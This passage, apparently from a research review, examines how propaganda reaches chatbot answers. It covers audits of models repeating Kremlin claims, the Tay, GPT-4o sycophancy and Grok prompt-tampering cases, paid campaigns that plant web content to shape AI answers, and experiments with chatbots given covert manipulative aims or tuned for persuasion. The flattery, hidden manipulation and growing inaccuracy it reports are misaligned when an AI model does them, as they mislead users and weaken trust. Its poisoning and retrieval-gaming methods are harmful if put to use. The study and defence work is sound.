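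All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once. One OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Mini, used it as evidence that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian army warehouses and shops. Overall, the answers divided as follows:

- 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.
- 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source.
- 16.6% endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate.

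The failure rate was 16.6%, or 47.5% if answers with missing context also count as failures. The lower figure is closer to what NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues tried to measure. Some of the models were small or old by mid-2026. OpenAI replied that its model had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. The results show that a sanctioned outlet can get into AI answers, but they are a poor guide to what ChatGPT users saw that summer.

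The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models, using neutral, biased and manipulative wording. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and disinformation experts checked its judgement. Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, but the judge was also a Claude model and might favour answers that resemble its own. Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. Euronews (2026) reports that all four Mistral versions it describes scored below 40% on detecting Kremlin claims.

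### Weaker answers in other languages

Sadeghi reports that NewsGuard tested the leading chatbots in seven languages in January 2025 and got the worst results in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. Poor results can have causes other than propaganda. When Greene and Shapiro and their partners asked models where, when and how people could vote in the 2026 US election, every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. A model may have learned less, or received less post-training, in that language. Auditors who compare languages should therefore include questions on topics that propagandists don't target.

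Some audits find little difference between languages. In ISD's test, 9 to 12 of the 60 answers in each language cited Russian state sources. The languages were English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, which all have large, mostly free presses. The audit of Latvia's election found a much wider gap between Russian and Latvian answers, which fits the link Waight and colleagues found between press control and slanted answers.

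Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, produced the most extreme result. In an article for the Kyiv Independent, a researcher describes asking six models about seven well-documented facts of the war. Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English. Each figure represents six of seven questions, which is a very small sample. Russia can also regulate Yandex directly, as China can DeepSeek, so the result is weak evidence of outsiders corrupting a model.

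### Tracing a false answer to its cause

An ordinary audit records what a chatbot says but not whether the claim came from training, retrieval or a mistake. A citation suggests the claim came from retrieval but doesn't prove it, because the model might have given the same answer without the cited page.

Auditors can narrow down the source of a repeated claim by turning web search off. The Estonian benchmark ran that way, according to gentic.news. Euronews reports that at least 12 of Mistral's answers referred to sanctioned outlets such as RT or Sputnik. If search was off, those references must have come from the model's training, though this would not show that anyone had planted the outlets' text in the training data.

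Very recent claims can help show that a chatbot is repeating something it did not learn in training. Russian state media reported the capture of Volnoye on 19 July 2026, and Mistral was repeating the claim in August, almost certainly too soon for it to have come from training.

GDI tried blocking 191 suspected sites from Claude's search results. The sites then appeared in the results for one answer, down from 30 of 34. But Claude agreed with the claim in 13 answers with the block and 10 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The block may have failed to reduce agreement because other pages carried the same claims. A larger test, repeated with search off, could show how much retrieval contributes, but not why the publishers wrote the pages.

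These audits don't show whether anyone believed an answer, because the auditors ask the questions themselves and already know that the claims are false. The audits also don't show how many people saw a similar answer. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies should publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. In the Eastmere example, such data would replace the invented numbers in the voters' column, but it wouldn't show what the voters thought of the answers.

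## Case reports: captured feedback and influence operations

An audit can show that a chatbot repeats a false claim without showing who is responsible. Case reports usually start with the actor, such as a government, a company or a crowd of pranksters, and then describe what happened to the product. Unlike most of the experiments, they involve real attackers and real products. But of the cases below, only Tay involves outsiders who deliberately tried to change a system that was learning from them, and it is unclear how much Tay learned.

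### Tay, 2016

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. According to CNN (2016), Tay picked up new language from the people who talked to it, so anyone who sent it a message had some control over its training signal. In less than a day it was praising Hitler and wishing death on feminists. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, Microsoft suspended the Twitter account within 16 hours of launch, after Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets. That is about 100 tweets a minute, too many for staff to check before they appeared.

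Many of Tay's worst tweets required no learning. Trolls made heavy use of a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed after "repeat after me", and a news report reprinted in the AI Incident Database traces many of the most offensive messages to it. Repeating a message need not have made Tay any more likely to insult the next person. CNN reports that users also tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements, which again may have affected only that conversation.

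Another article in the AI Incident Database argues that Tay also learned some of the trolls' language and used it unprompted. When a user innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". This is the closest the case comes to a corrupted signal reaching a bystander. But one reply doesn't show where the idea came from. The trolls may have taught Tay to talk about Hitler, or the text Microsoft built it on may have contained something similar.

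Staff may have written or edited some of the other replies. A Washington Post reporter noticed that Tay had given several people almost identical answers about the Gamergate controversy and suspected that employees had stepped in. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many tweets came from repetition, learning or editing. The trolls certainly captured Tay's output and probably some of its learning.

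Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and elsewhere blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. The problem was easy to find because the tweets were public, and there is no sign that Tay persuaded anyone. Tay's design also made the attack unusually easy. It seems to have learned from messages as they arrived, whereas developers now generally collect feedback before training on it, which gives them time to filter it.

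### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The episode shows that ordinary users' ratings can help change a product used by very many people, even when nobody is attacking it.

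The update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company has not published the weights it gave each signal, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while users' thumbs score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the thumbs make up 20% of the total, the frank answer leads by

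0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20

If they make up 40%, the lead is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Above 40%, the flattering answer wins, even though the primary signal is as accurate as before.

The ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and says only that each change "may have played a part". Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put more blame on feedback, saying the company had focused too much on users' short-term reactions.

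OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, while a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial probably shared a weakness with the training, because users who reward flattery in one will also reward it in the other.

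OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days after launch and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company has not published any measure of how the flattery affected users' beliefs or decisions, so experiments on flattery are a better source of evidence on those effects.

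This could encourage an attacker, since the ratings reached the model and the company's tests missed the result. But the change OpenAI noticed was in ChatGPT's general manner, so people could see it in all sorts of conversations. A successful campaign of false ratings about the Eastmere flood barrier, like the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, would change very few conversations, so the company and its users would have little reason to notice.

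### Grok, May 2025

A chatbot's sudden slant can also come from inside the company that makes it. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The next day xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

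The change did not involve Grok's training signals, so it took effect at once and xAI could reverse it just as quickly. Users noticed within hours because the replies were obviously out of place. If Grok had made the claim only when someone asked about South Africa, the change might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### A contract to shape chatbots' answers

The clearest documentary evidence that a government has paid to influence chatbots comes from filings under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign interests to register and file their contracts. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025. Its client was the media company Havas, acting for the State of Israel.

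The contract describes the work as a campaign against antisemitism. As Responsible Statecraft reported, one of its terms is to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The firm would also use search software called MarketBrew AI to improve the ranking of "relevant narratives". The rest is more conventional, and Shaw (2025), in *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT*, lists much of it:

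- at least 100 original videos, graphics, audio pieces or texts a month, and 5,000 variants of them
- 80% of this material tailored to young adults on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube
- 50 million paid views a month, at an average cost of under $2 per thousand
- $1.5 million a month from Havas for four months, or $6 million in all, with matching money from Parscale's firm

The required views would cost less than $100,000 a month at that price (50,000 × $2). So most of the money was for other things, but press accounts of the contract do not include the amount for chatbots. They also include no numerical target for "GPT framing", which could refer to training, retrieval or both. According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, "sentiment movement" among the people the firm reaches is one measure of its performance under the contract.

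The Washington Examiner found 11 websites the firm had set up. The firm presented one as a research and education platform, two as fact-checkers, and another as a blog about peace. Parscale confirmed the sites were meant to influence search results and chatbots. He rejected the description "foreign influence campaign" and said the firm was correcting false claims and had disclosed everything the law required.

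The sites name their sponsor, which is unusual for this kind of work. For example, an article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February about a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel ends with a notice that the firm distributes it on behalf of the State of Israel. But a chatbot can use a paragraph from the middle of the page and leave out the notice. The user would then get the argument without learning who paid for it, even though the publisher had broken no disclosure rule.

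The firm's technical partner targeted retrieval. In Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Scott Stouffer, founder of Market Brew, calls it a misconception that anyone can influence AI systems directly, and says a publisher can only make its information more likely to be retrieved. The team built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it picked up. It favoured tightly organised pages with solid sources and a factual tone. A crawler could still collect the sites for training, but none of these accounts includes a check for them in training data.

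Later payments were larger. A June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, or $31.5 million in total. The filing labels all of it "digital advertising" and does not mention GPT, so the increase isn't evidence of growing confidence in the chatbot work.

### Did the chatbots use the material?

A second, much cheaper campaign appeared in August 2026. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) found that the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an American think tank, is not a real one and publishes reports without bylines. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the advertising firm Piro runs the institute with Israeli money, and describes its essays as AI-written. The articles are part of a $100,000 campaign, according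 to US records cited in Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*. A Piro co-founder said the aim was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record.

The Guardian, in an article listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* (2026), counted more than half a million words on the site in nine days. That is roughly 670,000 tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor in laboratory models. This comparison overstates the campaign's strength, because plenty of other text about Gaza exists.

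Several people have tested whether chatbots use the material from the two campaigns:

| Who tested | Campaign | Test | Did chatbots use the material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parscale's team | Clock Tower X | Data not published | Yes, according to the team |
| Washington Examiner | Clock Tower X | Prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | No citations |
| Axios | Clock Tower X | A ChatGPT search using wording from one of the sites | No citations |
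| Piro | Hanover | Questions about Gaza, the Israeli army, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | Yes |
| Not named in the database entry | Hanover | Neutral questions to ChatGPT and Perplexity | Yes |
| Novara Media | Hanover | Similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity | No |

The firms that sell the service report success, but the three news outlets found none. The database entry does not name its tester, so it may just describe Piro's tests. The Axios result is stronger evidence against Clock Tower X than a single search would normally be, because a query that copies a page's wording should make that page easier to find. But a journalist who tries a few prompts could easily miss a site that appears in one answer in fifty. The negative tests rule out frequent citation, but they are weaker evidence against occasional citation, or against a chatbot using a page without linking to it.

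If Hanover's articles reached chatbots in August, it was almost certainly through retrieval, since they had been online for only days or weeks and a new model takes months to train. That month, the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that officials conceded the results were unimpressive so far, despite the millions spent. This is fairly good evidence because officials have little reason to understate their own programme's results.

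Nobody has published a measure of either campaign's effect on opinion. Axios notes that 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel in a 2026 Pew survey, up from 53% a year earlier. So the campaigns did not reverse the trend, but we cannot tell from these figures what opinion would have been without them.

### The false video about James Talarico

The Talarico case started with a video made for human viewers. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted the video, which was probably AI-generated and falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account. The research company Graphika and others linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar false accusation against Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, in the previous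 election cycle.

The next morning NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Both companies had announced election safeguards the month before. The claim was less than a day old, so the chatbots must have got it through retrieval.

The video was in a narrow sense an accusation, so given the wording of the question, a bare "yes" would have been literally true but badly misleading. A good answer had to add that the accusation was false or had no reliable source. On the first morning, a chatbot had little reporting from which to learn this, but it could still have told the user how weak the evidence was.

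AI Overview also cited pages that did not mention the matter. Readers can usually trace a claim to planted pages because the answer links to them, but a voter who followed these links would not have found where the claim came from. A voter might have noticed that the sources did not support the answer, or might have seen that there were sources and not checked them.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, argues that the chatbots gave the claim the authority of an answer and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. Her point about authority is plausible, but her point about reach has no figures behind it, since nobody has reported how many people asked about Talarico that morning or saw the AI answers. Many of those who asked about an accusation had probably already heard about the video. For them the chatbot would have confirmed a rumour instead of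 introducing it, which is a different effect but may matter just as much in a close race. Brandt also says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to target chatbots or only benefited from them.

### Operations that used ChatGPT as a tool

OpenAI regularly bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert propaganda and publishes reports on some of them. These operations are relevant because search tools and crawlers can find the text they post on the web under false names, even though the operators have no apparent interest in changing ChatGPT itself.

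OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. Operators who very likely worked from Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian speakers. OpenAI investigated those posts and found the larger operation behind them.

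OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The site also listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it, according to the council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

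The institute's own contribution was a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good and Western countries look bad. An invented index might be effective at influencing chatbots' answers, even if that was not its purpose, because it creates a small data void. OpenAI does not report testing whether any chatbot cited it.

The audience seems to have been small. Typical posts got few views, though related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation's spread from one to six. Category Three means activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences.

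### A research centre in Latin America

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* covered two more campaigns. The Russian one, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", ran an organization called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its apparent head, "Mia Clark", did not exist. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center hired real people in Latin America, who apparently did honest research without knowing that they worked for a Russian operation.

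The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of their work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to create false leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. But they mostly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with its models.

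OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the highest level it had given any operation it had disrupted. Antoniuk reports that a few of the operation's false stories spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. These responses are better evidence of reach than the operators' boasts to their superior that news outlets had picked up their stories. But a ministry's denial shows only that officials thought a claim worth answering, not how many citizens believed it.

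In the second campaign, which came from Iran, the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that activity increased after the US-Iran war began. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026, in about a dozen mostly small and midsize outlets. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

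Nobody has reported finding these articles in training data, and the Iranian operators may never have thought about language models. But such articles could be more useful for influencing a model than thousands of anonymous comments, because developers have less reason to distrust them. The Pravda network has so far had trouble gaining the same respectability.

### Undetected and failed operations

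Case reports describe only the operations that somebody found and chose to publish. OpenAI, for example, finds operations through the accounts that operators open with the company. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that operators may use different companies' models at different stages, so one developer may see only a small part of the work. A group that runs open models on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records. Clock Tower X's work is public because the firm registered, and a firm doing the same work secretly would have filed nothing.

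Failures can also go unreported. A company that buys 50 articles and sees no change in any chatbot has no reason to announce it, and a journalist has little reason to write about it. The published record could therefore greatly overstate or understate how often these operations succeed. Suppose 20 of 200 operations succeed. If outsiders learn of half the successes but only 5% of the failures, they will read about ten successes and nine failures, and conclude that such operations work about half the time when the true rate is 10%. If success instead depends on staying hidden, so that outsiders learn of only 2% of the successes, they will hear of an average of 0.4 successes and nine failures, and conclude that such operations almost never work.

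The published cases can't show which of the two patterns is closer to the truth. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University made a similar point in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* about OpenAI's first report on influence operations in 2024. The operations in it were mostly crude and ineffective, but he warned against reading too much into a single report.

The measures of success also differ. Operators count articles placed, platforms count views, and OpenAI rates how far a claim has spread. Each of these can rise without anyone changing their mind, and they may not even reflect the quality of the propaganda. Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models*, a summary of the February report, says that engagement depended largely on the reach and size of the accounts that posted the material. An operator with a big account might have done about as well without AI.

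The public record contains almost no cases of deliberately corrupted ratings after Tay. Perhaps few people have tried, or the attempts failed, or developers caught them and did not publish. Outsiders can find a planted website and show that a chatbot cites it, but only the developer can see that a group of accounts is giving a thumbs-up to the same false claim. OpenAI's reports on influence operations describe how people misuse ChatGPT's output. Similar reports on suspicious ratings, including attempts that had no effect on a model, would help outsiders work out why so few cases are public.

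## Experiments on people who talk to a biased AI

Laboratory experiments can measure how slanted answers affect people's beliefs. Researchers ask people for their views, have them talk to a slanted chatbot, and then ask again. These experiments test the last of the four links but usually skip the first two, because the researchers slant the chatbot themselves.

### Training a chatbot on changed minds

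One set of experiments also shows the effects of a training signal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The experiments covered 707 issues and produced 76,977 responses. These came from 42,357 people, according to a summary of the version that *Science* published in December 2025.

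Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. To see whether training could increase it, the researchers built a reward model that predicted persuasion:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations along with people's opinions before and after.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move.
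3. In new conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

This raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points on average. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That increase is close to 51%, the largest gain from post-training that the researchers report.

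The method works like ordinary preference training, except that the signal is a change of opinion instead of a thumbs-up. But the chatbot did not learn from the reward model. It wrote the same kinds of replies as before, and the reward model chose among them. If the replies' persuasive effects follow a bell curve, the average gain from choosing the best of k replies is

gain = ρ × s × m_k

where s is the spread of the replies' effects, ρ is the correlation between the predicted and the real effects, and m_k is how far the best of k random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 12 replies m_k is about 1.63, and for 20 it is about 1.87, so writing eight more replies increases the gain by only 15%. A chatbot that writes nearly the same reply every time has a small s and gains almost nothing. This may be why the method added only 0.6 points to models such as GPT-4.5, which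 developers had already post-trained heavily. Training the chatbot itself towards high scores could have a larger effect, since it could then learn to write replies it would not have written before.

Training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion. Giving the model personal details about the participant never added more than a point. By contrast, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers believe the two are the same size. OpenAI post-trained them differently and has not published how. Ordinary post-training can therefore change how persuasive a chatbot is, probably without anyone intending it.

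An outsider who could only give replies a thumbs-up could not easily copy this attack. The researchers knew how far each person's opinion had moved and controlled which replies people saw. A user's rating doesn't show how far anyone else's opinion moved or which replies they saw.

### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers also tested eight sets of instructions for the model. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points compared with 8.3). Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques from research on human persuasion, did worse than the simple instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

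The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model also reduced the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

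The false claims probably did not cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models may make more mistakes because they have to produce more facts. Someone who wants to turn Eastmere's voters against the flood barrier might therefore do as well with many true points about cost as with a made-up story about a collapse.

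A poisoned chatbot might add only one false sentence to a fair answer. If each claim shifts opinion by 0.3 points, that sentence would hardly change anyone's opinion of the barrier. But the true effect could be several times larger, because the 0.3 comes from comparing whole conversations under different instructions, and a claim about a collapse is much more alarming than an average claim.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of having a conversation. Conversations were more effective than messages, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. A voter who asks an AI one question and reads the answer is in much the same position as these participants, so a slanted answer can have a real effect without a long discussion, at least when the whole answer argues for one side.

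In a follow-up a month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested how well chatbots persuade voters about candidates in real elections. They recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election and assigned each a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

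A conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The effects on how people said they would vote were larger outside the United States. In the table, the comparison is between people whose chatbot supported the candidate and people whose chatbot supported the rival:

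| Election | Candidate | Increase in the share who said they would vote for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 percentage points |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures overstate one chatbot's effect because the comparison group had just heard the opposite case. Compared with people's answers before the conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's by 1.4. American voters had probably made up their minds about two very familiar candidates, which would explain the smaller effects. People would not resist a claim about an obscure flood barrier for that reason.

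American supporters of a candidate became slightly more likely to say they would vote after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them, while a chatbot that disagreed had no clear effect on their intention to vote. An attacker could therefore benefit even from reaching voters who already share the attacker's opinion.

The Canadian chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre was also less persuasive when it was told to avoid facts and evidence, raising his support by 2.5 points instead of 7.2. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge.

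If they are right, someone who planted false claims in the training data would not need to control the chatbot that later argues with voters. A campaign with no intent to deceive could build its chatbot on the poisoned model, and the chatbot would repeat the false claims. However, nobody has shown that the inaccuracies in this study came from planted text.

Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that about a third of the shift in opinion remained weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar result after a month.

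### Slanted autocomplete

In both of these studies, the chatbot argued openly for a position, but an outsider who poisons a model would prefer people not to notice the slant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested a less obvious kind of influence. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about a public issue while an AI assistant suggested ways to finish their sentences, and the suggestions favoured one side. The issues included standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

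In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant expressed attitudes closer to the AI's position. Most participants had not noticed that the suggestions were biased. Warning them about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

People may be especially open to influence when they are writing, because a suggestion they accept becomes part of their own argument. A person who has just written a paragraph against the death penalty may infer that they oppose it. If this is the reason, the result may not apply to someone who reads a chatbot's answer, which still clearly belongs to the chatbot. But it would apply to the many people who ask a chatbot to draft a letter or essay on a political subject.

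### Flattery

A flattering chatbot supports whatever the user already thinks, so it does not push everyone towards the same position. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who talked to a flattering one became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more.

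That last finding helps explain the flattery in the GPT-4o update. People gave higher ratings to the answers that made their judgement worse, so collecting more honest ratings would not fix the problem.

Flattery is not much use for spreading a new claim. A flattering chatbot could help the opponent in Eastmere keep existing critics of the barrier angry, but it would be just as supportive of residents who want the barrier built. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that users may find manipulation that comes from training particularly hard to recognise, because no one gave the model a malicious instruction.

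### Manipulative wording is a poor guide to success

Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues do not consistently predict success. Their evidence comes partly from two versions of a test in which they gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal. In one version, they told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue in the first version and 8.8% in the second. Both versions changed more minds than the control group's information cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to slanted reading material.

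Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, and speaking badly of another group correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause. The model may have used fear and guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, which would make those appeals look ineffective even if they were slightly persuasive.

The results also depended on the subject and the country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where its more restrained version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing leanings. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, possibly because of its safety training. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy experiments, people who talked to the model were more willing to sign a petition, but talking to it had no clear effect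 on whether they donated part of their payment.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) with everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps work. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK talk to GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as selling something or making the user dependent on it, and in others it had a benign hidden aim or none. A harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the harmful belief.

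The researchers then ran several published tests for manipulation and deception on the conversations. Scores on nearly all of these tests had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which had a correlation of only 0.14.

Asking language models to predict each person's new belief worked better. GPT-4o's predicted shifts had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ones. But its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, only slightly better than always predicting no change. That would have been off by 15.7 points, the average amount people's beliefs moved in either direction.

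A company that screened its chatbot for manipulative language would therefore learn little about whether the chatbot was changing people's minds.

### Why some warnings work better than others

The autocomplete experiments suggest that warnings do not help, but two studies from October 2026 found that they can. In the first, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the opposing political side.

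The strongest version of this warning reduced the change in belief by 28%. The share of strong believers who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read this version wrote and argued more, so they seem to have resisted the chatbot instead of ignoring it.

In theory, a moderately suspicious listener should behave roughly this way. In the earlier Eastmere calculation with Bayes' rule, a voter who thinks there is a 9% chance that someone has captured the chatbot should move about 28% less than one who trusts it completely. The match is partly luck, since the experiment measured agreement on a five-point scale rather than a probability, but the match does suggest that people can reduce their trust without abandoning it.

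The warning also had a cost, because the chatbot was giving people the standard view among economists.

Smith and colleagues ran the second study, and their warnings had a much larger effect. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice while it secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing them towards risky investments. About half saw an ordinary chat window. The others used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted them after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained what hidden aim it might serve.

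People without the interface moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The researchers had offered people topics on which their initial ratings were low, and very low ratings tend to rise a little when people are asked again. That might account for some of the movement in both groups, but not for the difference between them.

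| Study | What people learned | When | Reduction in belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant was biased | Before or after writing | None found |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT was biased against their party | Before the conversation | 28% |
| Smith and colleagues | Which replies used which tactics, and for what aim | During the conversation | 78% |

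The most likely explanation is that DISARM showed people what to distrust as they were reading it. After a general warning, readers still have to work out which suggestions are slanted, and a person busy writing an essay may not try. Labeling a particular phrase removes most of that work. The party warning falls in between because it indicated the supposed direction of the bias and gave people a reason to argue.

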